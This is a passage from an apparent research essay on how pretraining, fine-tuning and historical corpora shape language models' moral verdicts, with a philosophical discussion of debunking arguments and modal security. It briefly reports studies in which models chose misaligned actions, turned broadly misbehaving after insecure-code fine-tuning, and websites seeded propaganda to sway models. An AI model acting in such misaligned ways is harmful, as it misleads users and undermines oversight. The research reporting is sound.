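Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and its direction depended on the dataset. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smallest Llama model's probability of being neutral on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and responses, left that probability almost unchanged but raised the probability of support by 0.15. Each shift was toward the majority position in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral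 and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers typically use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so someone choosing between them for that purpose could change the model's position on immigration without meaning to.

Further training on two popular collections of preferred and rejected answers usually changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which seems slightly overstated, since support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under one method and 0.27 under another. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style rather than values. When they trained on pairs of answers they had written to take opposite sides, DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, proximal policy optimisation, still had almost no effect, probably because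 it penalises a model for moving far from its starting point.

Bhatia and colleagues did not vary pretraining, so their results don't show that it is unimportant. The OLMo model that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned the same way before post-training as after it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* similarly reports that models' internal activity separated concerns such as care, loyalty and sanctity after pretraining alone. Post-training only strengthened or weakened these distinctions. Making such distinctions is not the same as having a verdict, though, because a model needs to tell loyalty from fairness whether it respects loyalty or dismisses it.

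Pretraining may also influence the standards that post-training applies. Many developers use a reward model, a language model adapted to score another model's answers in place of human raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models and found that their values differed depending on the language model each had started from. For example, they differed in how they weighed agency, which includes achievement and independence, against communion, which covers ties to other people. The researchers also trained reward models with preference data from different sources and in different amounts, and this difference was surprisingly durable. Two developers could therefore use the same human preferences and still reward different answers.

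A model's values therefore come from more than one stage of training. Pretraining gives the model moral distinctions and some leanings, and a relatively small number of later examples can change which side its verdicts favor. An experiment would have to vary both stages to measure how much a particular verdict depends on each.

### Changing the moral content of pretraining

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most experiments of this kind continue the pretraining of an existing model on additional text. In an early example from 2023, Feng, Park and colleagues studied how partisan text affects models. According to the summary in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), they found that models picked up political biases from their training text, and that these biases affected practical tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

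In their experiment on scripted Chinese news, Waight and colleagues compared the effects of training Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese text: the scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of web pages. All three sets made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Because the other news articles matched the scripted ones in topic and date, subject matter alone cannot easily explain the extra effect.

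*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to varying the corpus from the beginning. The researchers trained models on about 550 billion tokens and added artificial documents amounting to roughly 1% of the total. On one set of test questions, a model without the additions chose misaligned actions, meaning ones its developers would not want, 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI systems raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. A small share of a corpus can evidently have a large effect. But the documents described how AI systems behave, so the model may have learned what to expect of a system like itself without learning much about right and wrong in general.

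*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) varies a more ordinary moral value, compassion for animals. It trained models on artificial documents expressing this value during midtraining, a late phase of pretraining that uses selected text, and trained another model on questions with compassionate answers. The hypothesis was that the documents would instil the value more robustly. But training on the documents used 5.12 million relevant tokens, while training on the questions and answers used only 0.19 million, so any advantage of the documents might come from quantity.

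In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took models that had acquired this compassion in midtraining and trained them further in either general helpfulness or computer programming. On English questions about animals, the models trained on programming scored 32 percentage points higher than those trained on helpfulness. On questions in other languages they scored 26 points higher, although all the later training was in English. So text can instil a moral outlook in pretraining, and ordinary post-training can then remove much of it. A survey of the finished model might find little of the moral outlook it learned from its corpus.

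### Narrow training with broad effects

Training examples can change a model's values without looking moral or political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The models then took left-wing or right-wing positions on subjects far from economics. Training on musical preferences, such as a liking for country music, had a similar effect, as did training on examples that imitated business uses, such as writing human-resources replies.

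A plausible explanation is that certain opinions tend to occur together in the corpus. If people who favour low taxes in their writing also tend to favour strict policing, then training a model towards the first opinion may also move it towards the second. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports that showing a model the fine-tuning examples in a prompt indicated which way fine-tuning would move it, which fits this explanation. But the cause remains unknown, and the experiments covered only two dimensions, left versus right and science versus pseudoscience. Mixing in an equal amount of neutral data did not remove the effect.

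Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, and it answered "no" when asked whether it was aligned with human values.

Values can also pass from one model to another through answers that have nothing to do with values. Liu and colleagues had their opinionated models answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and the interpretation of sentences, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models tended to take on their teachers' leanings, but only slightly. On the covered questions, the average gap in agreement between models with opposite teachers was 0.015 to 0.056, depending on the smaller model, while the teachers differed by 0.63. This shows that the answers carried some information about opinion, but the effect is much too small to suggest that training on such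 answers would reverse many moral verdicts.

These experiments show that training data on unrelated subjects could affect a moral verdict. A developer checking whether a verdict was safe could not search only for data on its subject, because an economics dataset or a batch of programming exercises might matter too.

### The developer's choices

Developers shape some of a model's moral verdicts deliberately. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave, including on ethical questions. Staff write and revise these documents, and the companies use them to guide post-training. Both encourage models to be even-handed on contested political questions, so a model may decline to take a side because its developer wanted it to.

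Developers also make moral choices about the corpus itself. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its pretraining text. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), they did so because unfiltered Russian data could teach the model "anti-LGBT hate speech" and justifications for military aggression. The paper also describes a network of pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. A developer that filtered less strictly could have ended up with different text without choosing a different moral outlook.

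Choices like these seem much closer to the actual world than a corpus from another civilisation. A company might well have worded part of its guidelines differently, chosen Alpaca over WildChat, or bought examples from another supplier. If the method is "train a model as a competent modern developer would", then whether a verdict is safe depends partly on what other developers would have chosen. The experiments suggest that such choices can reverse a model's position on a divisive question.

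Some verdicts are more vulnerable to changes in the training data than others. If a dataset would lead a model to defend slavery, the developer would very probably notice before release and discard the dataset or retrain the model. A released model that defended slavery is therefore a more distant possibility than the dataset alone would suggest. A shift from neutrality on immigration to mild support for it might go unnoticed. Testing and correction thus protect the verdicts on which developers have firm views, but they protect true verdicts only if those views are right. A company that held a mistaken moral view would correct its models towards it.

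### From party politics to moral culture

Most of the controlled evidence concerns American political opinion, and it is unclear how far it applies to moral culture. Democrats and Republicans share a language, a legal system and many moral assumptions. Although Liu and colleagues picked questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed, the full distributions of answers were often similar. Some of the Pew questions are also about policy or personal experience and have little to do with morality.

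The training data in these experiments also differ from the text a moral culture produces. Each example gives an opinion as the answer to a survey question, but people seldom state outright the moral views they share with everyone around them. Their writing reflects those views indirectly, through which characters a novelist expects readers to pity or what a journalist leaves unexplained. Another culture may also have moral concepts that the survey lacks, so training on its text could change which considerations a model raises as well as which option it chooses.

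Researchers can use fiction to study these less explicit influences. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues fine-tuned modern models on 593 bestselling novels, one decade at a time from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then asked the models to complete sentences, including one about a company's chief executive. The executive was a woman in 8% of completions after training on 1950s novels and in 22% after training on 2010s novels.

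With 50 completions per prompt, this is a rise from four women to eleven, and the figures for the decades in between fluctuate. Another headline result is weaker still. The share of completions that associated Muslims with defacing a monument rose from 26% for the 1990s to 38% for the 2000s, which Madhusudan and colleagues connect with the attacks of September 2001, but the share was already 36% for the 1980s. The completions also show associations rather than moral verdicts. A completion that makes a chief executive a man does not imply that women should not run companies. And because the researchers began with modern models, each one had already learned a great deal from other text. Training on old text alone avoids this problem.

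There are still good reasons to expect the general effect to carry over. Training uses the same loss formula for text about tax rates and text about the treatment of widows, and a model has no separate way of learning morals that would protect it from a one-sided corpus. The comparison between evangelical Protestants and everyone else, which is probably the closest of the three to a difference in moral culture, gave results much like those for the political parties. The experiments on compassion for animals also involve a moral value that does not simply follow party lines.

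The size of the effect is much less certain. Fine-tuning on 2,500 short answers, most of them from one party, gives a model few examples that contradict that party's views. A real corpus also contains dissent, victims' complaints, foreign books and arguments that their authors failed to follow to their conclusions. These could make a verdict harder to change, or have no effect if they are rare enough.

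The experiments are also most informative about questions that already divide people. They are good evidence that a model's verdict on immigration or abortion would change if it were trained on a moderately different selection of examples. They are much weaker evidence that this would change a verdict almost every available writer shares, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong. A fair test of that verdict would need a large body of text from people who disagreed with it, and it is doubtful that any society has left one.

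## Models trained only on historical text

Much historical writing supports moral views that most readers now reject, although no large body of writing defends torturing people for fun. Some nineteenth-century authors argued for slavery or against votes for women, and many more took such views for granted. Training a model from scratch on their writing and nothing later is about as close as anyone can now get to replacing a corpus with one from a different moral culture.

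It is cheaper to tell a modern model to answer like a person from 1910 than to train a new model only on historical text, but the modern model keeps everything it learned from later text. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget that the Second World War followed.

Further training on old text has a similar drawback. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining two sizes of Llama 3 on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They then measured the values of the resulting 18 models on 19 dimensions, using 5,104 questions. But Llama 3 had already been trained on the modern web, so even the thirteenth-century models had learned from modern text. Qiu and colleagues also taught the models to follow instructions using modern conversations, which they chose because they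 seemed timeless and morally neutral. Some of these conversations came from Alpaca, the dataset that made a model more supportive of immigration in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

### Whose writing the models learn from

Several groups have now trained models on old text alone. The training text for talkie stops at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Luo and colleagues ended the corpus for TypewriterLM in 1913, the last year before the First World War. Göttlich and colleagues trained versions of Ranke-4B with different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) uses Polish text, mostly from periodicals, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the approach to classical Chinese.

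| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Size of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 3.1 billion words |

These corpora mainly record the views of people who could get into print. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus, while records of the Old Bailey, a London criminal court where ordinary people gave evidence, make up 0.07%. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked 70 copies of it about their age, profession and home. The speakers in the answers were overwhelmingly male and often lived in London, with professions such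 as physician and journalist.

talkie doesn't represent the year 1930 in particular, either. When Breen asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One answer named Herbert Hoover as the American president, and another named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade. This vagueness is not a serious problem for studying corpus-dependence, because the whole century before 1930 differed morally from the present. But it does mean that talkie's verdicts are poor evidence of what people believed in 1930.

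The make-up of a corpus can also depend on small accidents. Kocur left out Polona, the Polish national library's digital collection, because its server blocked access to the text in the summer of 2026, even though Polona has the best newspapers of the period. By November, anyone could download the public-domain text without logging in. If he had started a few months later, his models could easily have learned from a different selection of the Polish press. That possibility is close in the sense relevant to safety, unlike one in which a company trains its main chatbot only on Victorian books.

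### Keeping later text out

Scans of old books often include modern introductions, footnotes and library notices, and catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Even a small amount of later text might matter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, artificial documents making up about 1% of a corpus greatly changed how the models behaved.

talkie's developers filtered out documents containing sequences of words typical of later periods, but some later text got through. In an example they published, talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the released model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They are clear, however, that the released model knows some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

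Kocur's checks show why filtering is difficult. He could search for words such as "gestapo", but not for "stalin", which appeared as a surname in the press in 1914. Future dates were also unreliable, because scanning software had misread the year 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a text from 1908 discussed a loan that would run until 1968. When he compared 3,978 documents with the Internet Archive's records, he found 13 scans from its lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. He could not have identified any of the 13 from their catalogue dates. He estimates that later text in the transcribed literary works in his corpus makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole. The higher figure counts every work whose author or translator lived past 1918, so it is probably much too high.

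Researchers can also test the finished model by measuring how much a piece of text surprises it:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

where $p(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model gives to the text. For Kocur's largest model, words from after 1918 cost about 3.1 more bits per byte than words from the period. This means that the model gave each byte of the later words a probability about $2^{3.1} \approx 8.6$ times lower on average. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Historical-text models found events after their cutoffs more surprising, while the modern Llama 3.1 was about equally surprised by events from all periods.

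These tests detect later words and facts, but they could easily miss later moral attitudes. For example, a modern editor's preface condemning slavery might not mention anything that happened after 1913. Leaked modern attitudes would tend to make a model trained on old text agree with a modern one, so leakage may hide some disagreements between talkie and GPT-5.5, but it is unlikely to have caused many.

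### Post-training without modern values

A model trained only on historical text needs some post-training before it can hold a conversation, and most available examples are modern. Göttlich and colleagues say they fine-tuned Ranke-4B only on text from before its cutoff. talkie's developers began with old manuals but then used ratings from Claude, which led an earlier version to answer in lists like a modern chatbot.

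Luo and colleagues were stricter. They first made 1,000 training examples in which almost every word of the response came from a passage written before 1913. Claude Opus wrote the questions for these responses, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for many more old passages, which produced 287,860 further examples. A modern language model judged which examples were good enough to keep, so some modern influence could still have entered through selection. If the model gave low ratings to responses with harsh moral views, it could have removed them even though their wording was old.

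Training on old manuals can also distort a model's moral verdicts. Breen thinks talkie had ample knowledge of the 1920s before post-training but sounded more late Victorian afterwards, because its conversational training used books such as an 1859 etiquette guide. Etiquette manuals describe how respectable people should behave, so they may have made talkie more conventional than the newspapers and novels in its training text would have. Modern ratings and old manuals could therefore have moved talkie's verdicts in opposite directions, and it is unclear which had more influence.

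### Twelve moral questions

Yakura and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of moral judgments between a model trained on historical text and a modern one. They began with about 420 survey questions, many asked by the polling company Gallup between 1935 and 1969, and a separate list of 44 from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. They kept questions that asked for a moral judgment and would make sense to people both before 1930 and today. For example, they rejected a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer because it asks about a fact. Of the 41 questions left, they chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

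The twelve questions concern married women working for pay, contraception, the death penalty, spanking children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and openly homosexual teachers.

The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral words in it, such as "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". Some sentences needed several attempts. For example, they added "deliberately" to "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" because talkie responded as if it were about childbirth. They asked for the verdict and the reason separately because talkie tended to repeat its verdict as its reason. The model first completed the sentence with a one-word judgment. The researchers then put that word into the sentence and asked for a reason of at most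 twelve words.

The model's 25 answers to each item almost never repeated a reason, so only the verdicts could have a majority. The researchers chose one complete answer per item to represent the model. They required a coherent reason, then favoured answers that gave the model's usual verdict.

talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable", on the ground that no punishment could be too severe for "a crime so dreadful". It also called spanking a child who misbehaves "justifiable", because "it prevents him from doing worse". On ten of the twelve items, GPT-5.5 took the opposite side from talkie.

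Yakura and colleagues used these answers in an experiment with 240 people. Those who talked with talkie came away with a lower opinion of past morals, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. This inconsistency suggests that a corpus can contain a principle that conflicts with some of its own verdicts. The model had evidently learned the principle but did not always apply it to particular cases.

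### What weakens the comparison

The choice of questions made disagreement likely. Pollsters don't usually ask whether murder is wrong, and Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about moral questions on which people in 1930 and today agree.

The researchers also restricted GPT-5.5 to two options, after it had avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 preliminary answers. If each of the twelve items received 25 of those 300 answers, GPT-5.5 could have avoided a position most of the time on anywhere from zero to seven items. Röttger and colleagues found that small changes in how they forced models to choose could reverse the answers, so some of the ten disagreements may depend on the method used to force a choice.

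To check talkie, Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts on the eight Gallup items with the earliest poll results available. The verdicts matched on five of the eight, or five of seven if abortion is excluded because the poll asked about a specific case and the item did not. This is weak evidence that talkie reflects the opinions of its period, because coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls about 36% of the time and at least five of seven about 23% of the time. But a mismatch doesn't show that talkie was wrong about its period, since the polls were taken after its cutoff, some of them decades after, and published authors may have disagreed with the public.

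It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the verdicts. Yakura and colleagues write in one appendix that they used the version with post-training, and in another that the historical model had no instruction tuning and could not follow instructions. Yet they gave it instructions, such as to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment. They may have used one version to collect the verdicts and another for the conversations. If the verdicts came from the version without post-training, Claude's ratings could not have affected them, but the study would then be comparing a model with no post-training to one with a great deal of it. Anyone could investigate this by putting the twelve items to both versions, which the developers offer on their release page, talkie-lm.

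Even without this uncertainty, the comparison would not show how much of the disagreement comes from moral culture, because the two models also differ in many other ways.

### At least ten errors in 24 verdicts

The disagreements still put a limit on how reliable the two models can be, whatever caused them. Suppose each item has exactly one true answer, as a moral realist might think. When the models take opposite sides, exactly one of them is wrong. Write $E_T$ and $E_G$ for the numbers of errors that talkie and GPT-5.5 make over the twelve items, and $s$ for the number of items on which they agree but are both wrong. Then

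$$E_T + E_G = 10 + 2s \geq 10$$

so at least ten of the 24 verdicts are false, or about 42%. The two numbers cannot both be below five, so at least one model is wrong on five or more of the twelve items.

The data don't show which model is right about the ten disputed items. GPT-5.5 could be right on all of them, talkie could be, or each could be right on five. Someone already sure there is nothing wrong with interracial marriage can count an error against talkie, assuming "unsuccessful" expressed disapproval. But this relies on their moral judgment, and someone who agreed with talkie's verdicts could use the same method to count errors against GPT-5.5.

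If moral views have improved over time, that is a reason to trust the more recent model, but the twelve verdicts can't confirm that they have. Qiu and colleagues assume this improvement in one of their tests, which gives a model a higher score the closer its values are to those of later centuries. They may be right about the general direction of history, and most people today would agree that the abolition of slavery was progress. However, a model trained on text from the 2130s might disagree with GPT-5.5 as often as the older model does, and anyone who always trusted the later model would then have to side against GPT-5.5.

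The assumption that each item has one true answer is also debatable, because the items are general and the right answer may depend on circumstances. Abortion was more dangerous in the period covered by talkie's corpus, and a married woman who took a job during high unemployment might have been taking it from someone whose family had no other income. Two models could apply the same moral principles but reach different verdicts because their training texts describe different conditions, and each verdict might be true of the conditions described in that model's text. Old text also contains scientific errors, which could lead a model to a false moral verdict even if its moral principles were sound.

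If $k$ of the ten disagreements are not real contradictions, the minimum number of errors falls to $10 - k$. The same adjustment applies if GPT-5.5 took a side only because it had to. In the most extreme case, it would usually have declined to take a position on seven of the disputed items. Declining is not an error, so the models would contradict each other on only three items and make at least three errors. But if an act is sometimes wrong and sometimes not, a model that always condemns it and one that always approves of it are both mistaken, and the total exceeds the minimum.

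What the errors mean for safety depends on how one describes the method. If the method is "learn from whatever one's culture has written", both models used it, and at least 42% of their verdicts on these items were false. That rate is far too high for any version of safety that limits the error rate, provided both corpora count as close. If the method is "learn from the modern web", talkie's errors are irrelevant, and GPT-5.5 might have made no errors or ten.

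### A fairer test with talkie's twin

Yakura and colleagues recognise that talkie's modern twin would make a closer comparison, but there appears to be no published study in which both models were asked moral questions. The twin was trained on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Its developers have released it without post-training, so the natural first comparison is with the version of talkie that also has none.

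A researcher could give both models the same unfinished sentences, in many wordings, and read off the probabilities of their next words. This avoids having to force a choice or pick a representative answer. For each sentence, the score would be

$$v = \log \frac{p(\text{approving words})}{p(\text{disapproving words})}$$

which is positive if the model leans towards approval and negative if it leans towards disapproval. The words would have to be ones that both models know, such as "right", "wrong", "proper" and "wicked". If the average score for an item were positive for one model and negative for the other, their verdicts would conflict.

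The items should include acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as torturing someone for fun, as well as old controversies and questions that are still disputed. The researcher should choose them before seeing the models' answers. If the twins gave different verdicts on married women's work but the same verdict on torture, this would be good evidence that the first verdict depends more on the corpus than the second does. If they gave mostly the same verdicts on the twelve items where talkie and GPT-5.5 differed, GPT-5.5's size or post-training would explain the original result better than the age of talkie's text.

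The researcher should also check that both models understood the questions, because talkie learned from scanned pages full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on old text read by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge, even after the developers removed questions that made no sense for 1930. The researcher could detect misunderstandings by adding details that should reverse the verdict in either period, such as permission to read someone's diary. If the permission didn't change a model's verdict, the model would not have understood the case well enough for its verdict to count as evidence.

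The next step would be to give both models the same post-training on modern examples and ask the questions again. If talkie's verdicts then matched its twin's, post-training can overcome the influence of the corpus on those questions. If they still disagreed, the corpus would have an effect that a developer could not remove with standard examples alone. Repeating the test with the old manuals in place of the modern examples would show how much the manuals had contributed to talkie's verdicts.

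Even this experiment would not completely isolate moral culture. talkie's text comes from books, newspapers, patents and court cases, while the twin's comes from the web, which differs in subject and style. A second twin trained on modern books, newspapers and court cases would be a better match. Also, with only one talkie and one twin, a disagreement could be due to chance in training, as with the one model in a hundred that gave a different verdict from the rest in the worked example. Training each model several times would settle this, but it would be expensive. A less expensive check is to compare the versions of Ranke-4B, which have different cutoffs. If approval of married women's work rose steadily from the 1913 version to the 1946 version, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

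## Whether dependence on the corpus gives a reason for doubt

Suppose researchers compared talkie with its twin and found that some verdicts depend on the corpus. Take a modern chatbot that almost always answers that spanking a misbehaving child is wrong. talkie approved of spanking. If it did so because its training text is old, the modern chatbot would probably have approved too had it learned only from old books. That alone would not show that anything is wrong with the answer the modern chatbot actually gives.

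### The argument and its two conclusions

The case against counting the verdict as knowledge can be set out in steps:

1. The chatbot's verdict is that spanking is wrong.
2. The same training on text from another moral culture would have produced the opposite verdict, even with the moral truth unchanged.
3. The developer could easily have used such text, and learning from it would have been the same method.
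4. A verdict is not knowledge if the same method could easily have produced a false verdict on the same question.
5. Therefore, the chatbot's verdict is not knowledge.

This conclusion follows whether or not spanking is wrong, provided that the two verdicts really contradict each other. If spanking is wrong, the other corpus would have produced a false verdict, so the actual one is unsafe. If spanking is not wrong, the actual verdict is false, and nobody can know something false.

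A different argument concerns a person who relies on the chatbot:

6. A user learns that premises 1 to 3 are true.
7. Someone who learns that a source could easily have given the opposite answer should trust its answer less, unless she has an independent reason to think the actual answer is the better one.
8. Therefore, the user should trust the verdict less.

The conclusion about knowledge could be true even if nobody suspected it, but the conclusion about trust depends on what the user has found out. If a respectable newspaper wrongly reported that the developer had trained the chatbot on a sect's pamphlets, its readers should trust the chatbot less, even though the chatbot's verdicts would be as safe as before.

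Learning that a belief is unsafe does not always call for doubt, either. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a mad scientist who rolled a die and would have put your brain in a vat if it had landed on anything but six. You could very easily have been wrong about having hands, but learning this gives you no reason to doubt that you do. (One could object that a brain in a vat forms its beliefs by another method.) So even if premise 4 is right about knowledge, premise 7 needs a separate defence.

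Premise 7 describes an undermining defeater. Proof that a witness was in another town at the time of the crime removes a reason for believing the accused guilty without showing that he is innocent. Similarly, dependence on the corpus could remove the user's reason for thinking that spanking is wrong, but it would not be evidence that spanking is acceptable.

### Evolution and upbringing

Charles Darwin had a similar thought about people. In a passage Bogardus quotes, he supposed that if humans grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

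Sharon Street (2006) and Richard Joyce both argued from evolution's influence on our moral beliefs. People who believed that they should feed their children tended to have more surviving children, whether or not the belief was true. Street concluded that a realist must treat any match between our moral beliefs and the moral truth as a remarkable coincidence. She was arguing against realism, not morality. Joyce concluded that we should be agnostic about moral claims until we find solid evidence for or against them. Clarke-Doane doubts that the argument can be used against realism. If a man tells us about a new species of bird and we then learn that he is a pathological liar, we give up our beliefs about the species, but we don't conclude that facts about birds depend on our opinions.

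These arguments combine two objections to our moral beliefs, that moral truth plays no part in explaining them and that they could easily have been different. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) argues that the first objection fails and the second succeeds. He compares moral beliefs to a whale's tail, which is horizontal while a fish's is vertical. The horizontal tail gives whales no special advantage in the sea. They have it because their ancestors were land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. If our moral outlook reflects accidents of ancestry in the same way, Mogensen thinks, we have a reason to doubt it. Corpus-dependence is evidence of this kind of contingency, but it is not by itself evidence about whether moral truth helped to shape the corpus.

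The same worry arises about upbringing and education. G. A. Cohen, who studied philosophy at Oxford, noticed that most of his contemporaries there accepted a distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on the world, while most people who had studied at Harvard rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him because he did not think his arguments were better than those of the Harvard students. Adam Elga took up the problem in an unpublished paper, *Lucky to Be Rational*. Philip Kitcher, whom Bogardus quotes, applied it to religion, arguing that if Christians had been born among Aboriginal Australians, they would have believed in the Dreamtime as firmly as they believe in the Resurrection.

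Probably the strongest reply is that such discoveries are not in themselves a reason for doubt. Roger White argued in 2010 that they matter, if at all, because they reveal disagreement or unreliability. Katia Vavova argued in 2018 that someone should change her mind only to the extent that they give her good independent reason to think she is mistaken.

Some cases about hypnotists support this reply. Derek Parfit imagined discovering that a hypnotist had tossed a coin to decide whether to make you believe that incest between siblings is wrong. You could not reasonably go on assuming that the belief was true. *No need to get up from the armchair* (Baras 2020) adds two variations. In one, a hypnotist would have made you believe that incest is permissible if he hadn't got stuck in traffic. You could easily have believed otherwise, but this seems no reason to give up your belief. In the other,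 the hypnotist does toss his coin, but neither the toss nor its result could have been different. Your belief is no longer contingent, but the discovery is just as disturbing as in Parfit's case. Contingency therefore seems neither sufficient nor necessary for doubt.

Like the hypnotist stuck in traffic, a corpus the chatbot never used could have changed its verdict but had no effect on the actual one. It matters more whether the corpus it did use was a good guide or closer to a coin flip. The experiments provide some independent evidence on this. Where talkie and GPT-5.5 contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and these errors suggest that learning from whatever a culture has written is an unreliable way to answer contested moral questions. White and Vavova could accept this as a reason for caution about the verdict on spanking, though a weaker one if the chatbot's method was narrower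 than that.

### Modal security

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a more exact principle, modal security, according to which information undermines a belief only if it gives reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Suppose you learn that you took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a certain claim or its denial. The principle explains why you should stop relying on your belief about that claim. You could easily have believed the opposite, so you have reason to doubt that your belief is safe.

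Modal security seems to protect moral beliefs from Street's and Joyce's arguments. They point out that we can explain moral beliefs without mentioning moral truth. But that gives no reason to think that the basic moral truths or people's beliefs about them could easily have been different, and so no reason to doubt that the beliefs are safe.

The sensitivity test also gives the debunker little help. It faces the same difficulty about necessary truths when applied to basic principles, and beliefs about particular people and acts seem to pass it.

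This defence works less well for a chatbot. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede in a footnote that if the explanation of our moral beliefs could easily have been different, we quickly get a reason to think the beliefs could have been different too. A retraining experiment can provide such a reason. Suppose the developer could just as easily have bought any of ten modern datasets, and training on four of them produces a chatbot that approves of spanking. That is a reason to doubt that the chatbot's verdict on spanking is safe, so modal security allows it to undermine a user's belief. If training on any of the ten produces a chatbot that condemns torture, the experiment gives no such reason to doubt the verdict on torture. The chatbot would have been bound to condemn it, just as evolution may have bound people to care for their children.

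talkie's disagreement alone does not show that the chatbot's verdict on spanking is unsafe, because talkie's corpus is too remote a possibility. The choice of method causes trouble as well. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that one can always describe a method in a way that makes a belief safe and in another way that makes it unsafe. In a borderline case, therefore, modal security may not tell a user whether to doubt the verdict.

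Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that no version they examine is both plausible and strong enough to stop the evolutionary argument. A modest version requires only that the information leave someone unjustified in believing that her belief is safe and sensitive. Consider how a man called Dan might defend his belief that promises create obligations:

1. Promises create obligations in every close world.
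2. Evolution would have led him to believe this in every close world.
3. So he could not easily have been mistaken about it.

Dan's case for the safety of his moral belief starts from the very belief being challenged. If learning that moral facts do not explain his beliefs undermines that belief, it also undermines his case for its safety. Korman and Locke describe this as "defeat trickles up". The modest version therefore does not block the evolutionary argument.

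A stricter version requires positive reason to think the belief is unsafe or insensitive. This would block the argument, but it fails in ordinary cases. For example, Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she trusts him because Ben vouches for him. She then hears from an excellent source that nobody should trust Ben. Ben may have been right about Abe by luck, so she has no reason to think Abe is unreliable, but she should clearly stop relying on what Abe told her.

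Clarke-Doane and Baras noticed this problem themselves, so they allow that information can also undermine a belief by undermining the further belief that the first one is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that this revives the evolutionary argument, because that argument also undermines Dan's belief that his own beliefs are safe.

If they are right, modal security cannot stop the evolutionary argument, but the argument might still fail for another reason. Their criticism matters less when corpora disagree. If four of ten datasets lead a model to approve of spanking, that is a positive reason to think the verdict unsafe, which satisfies even the stricter version. The criticism matters more for torture, where all ten agree. A developer who defends that verdict by saying that the people who wrote all ten datasets had decent moral views is in Dan's position, because she is relying on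 the kind of moral judgment in dispute.

### Knowledge as an achievement

Klenk argues that modal security is false because a belief can be safe and sensitive and still not be knowledge. In his example, a princess believes everything in her green book because she loves the colour green. Her father has ordered that only mathematical truths go into it, and his mathematicians never make a mistake. He would have done the same for any book she liked. She could not easily have gone wrong, but she does not seem to know the truths in the book. Klenk's explanation is that knowledge is an achievement, so a person's own ability must contribute significantly to her getting the truth. He thinks that if the princess discovered that hers did not, this would undermine her beliefs.

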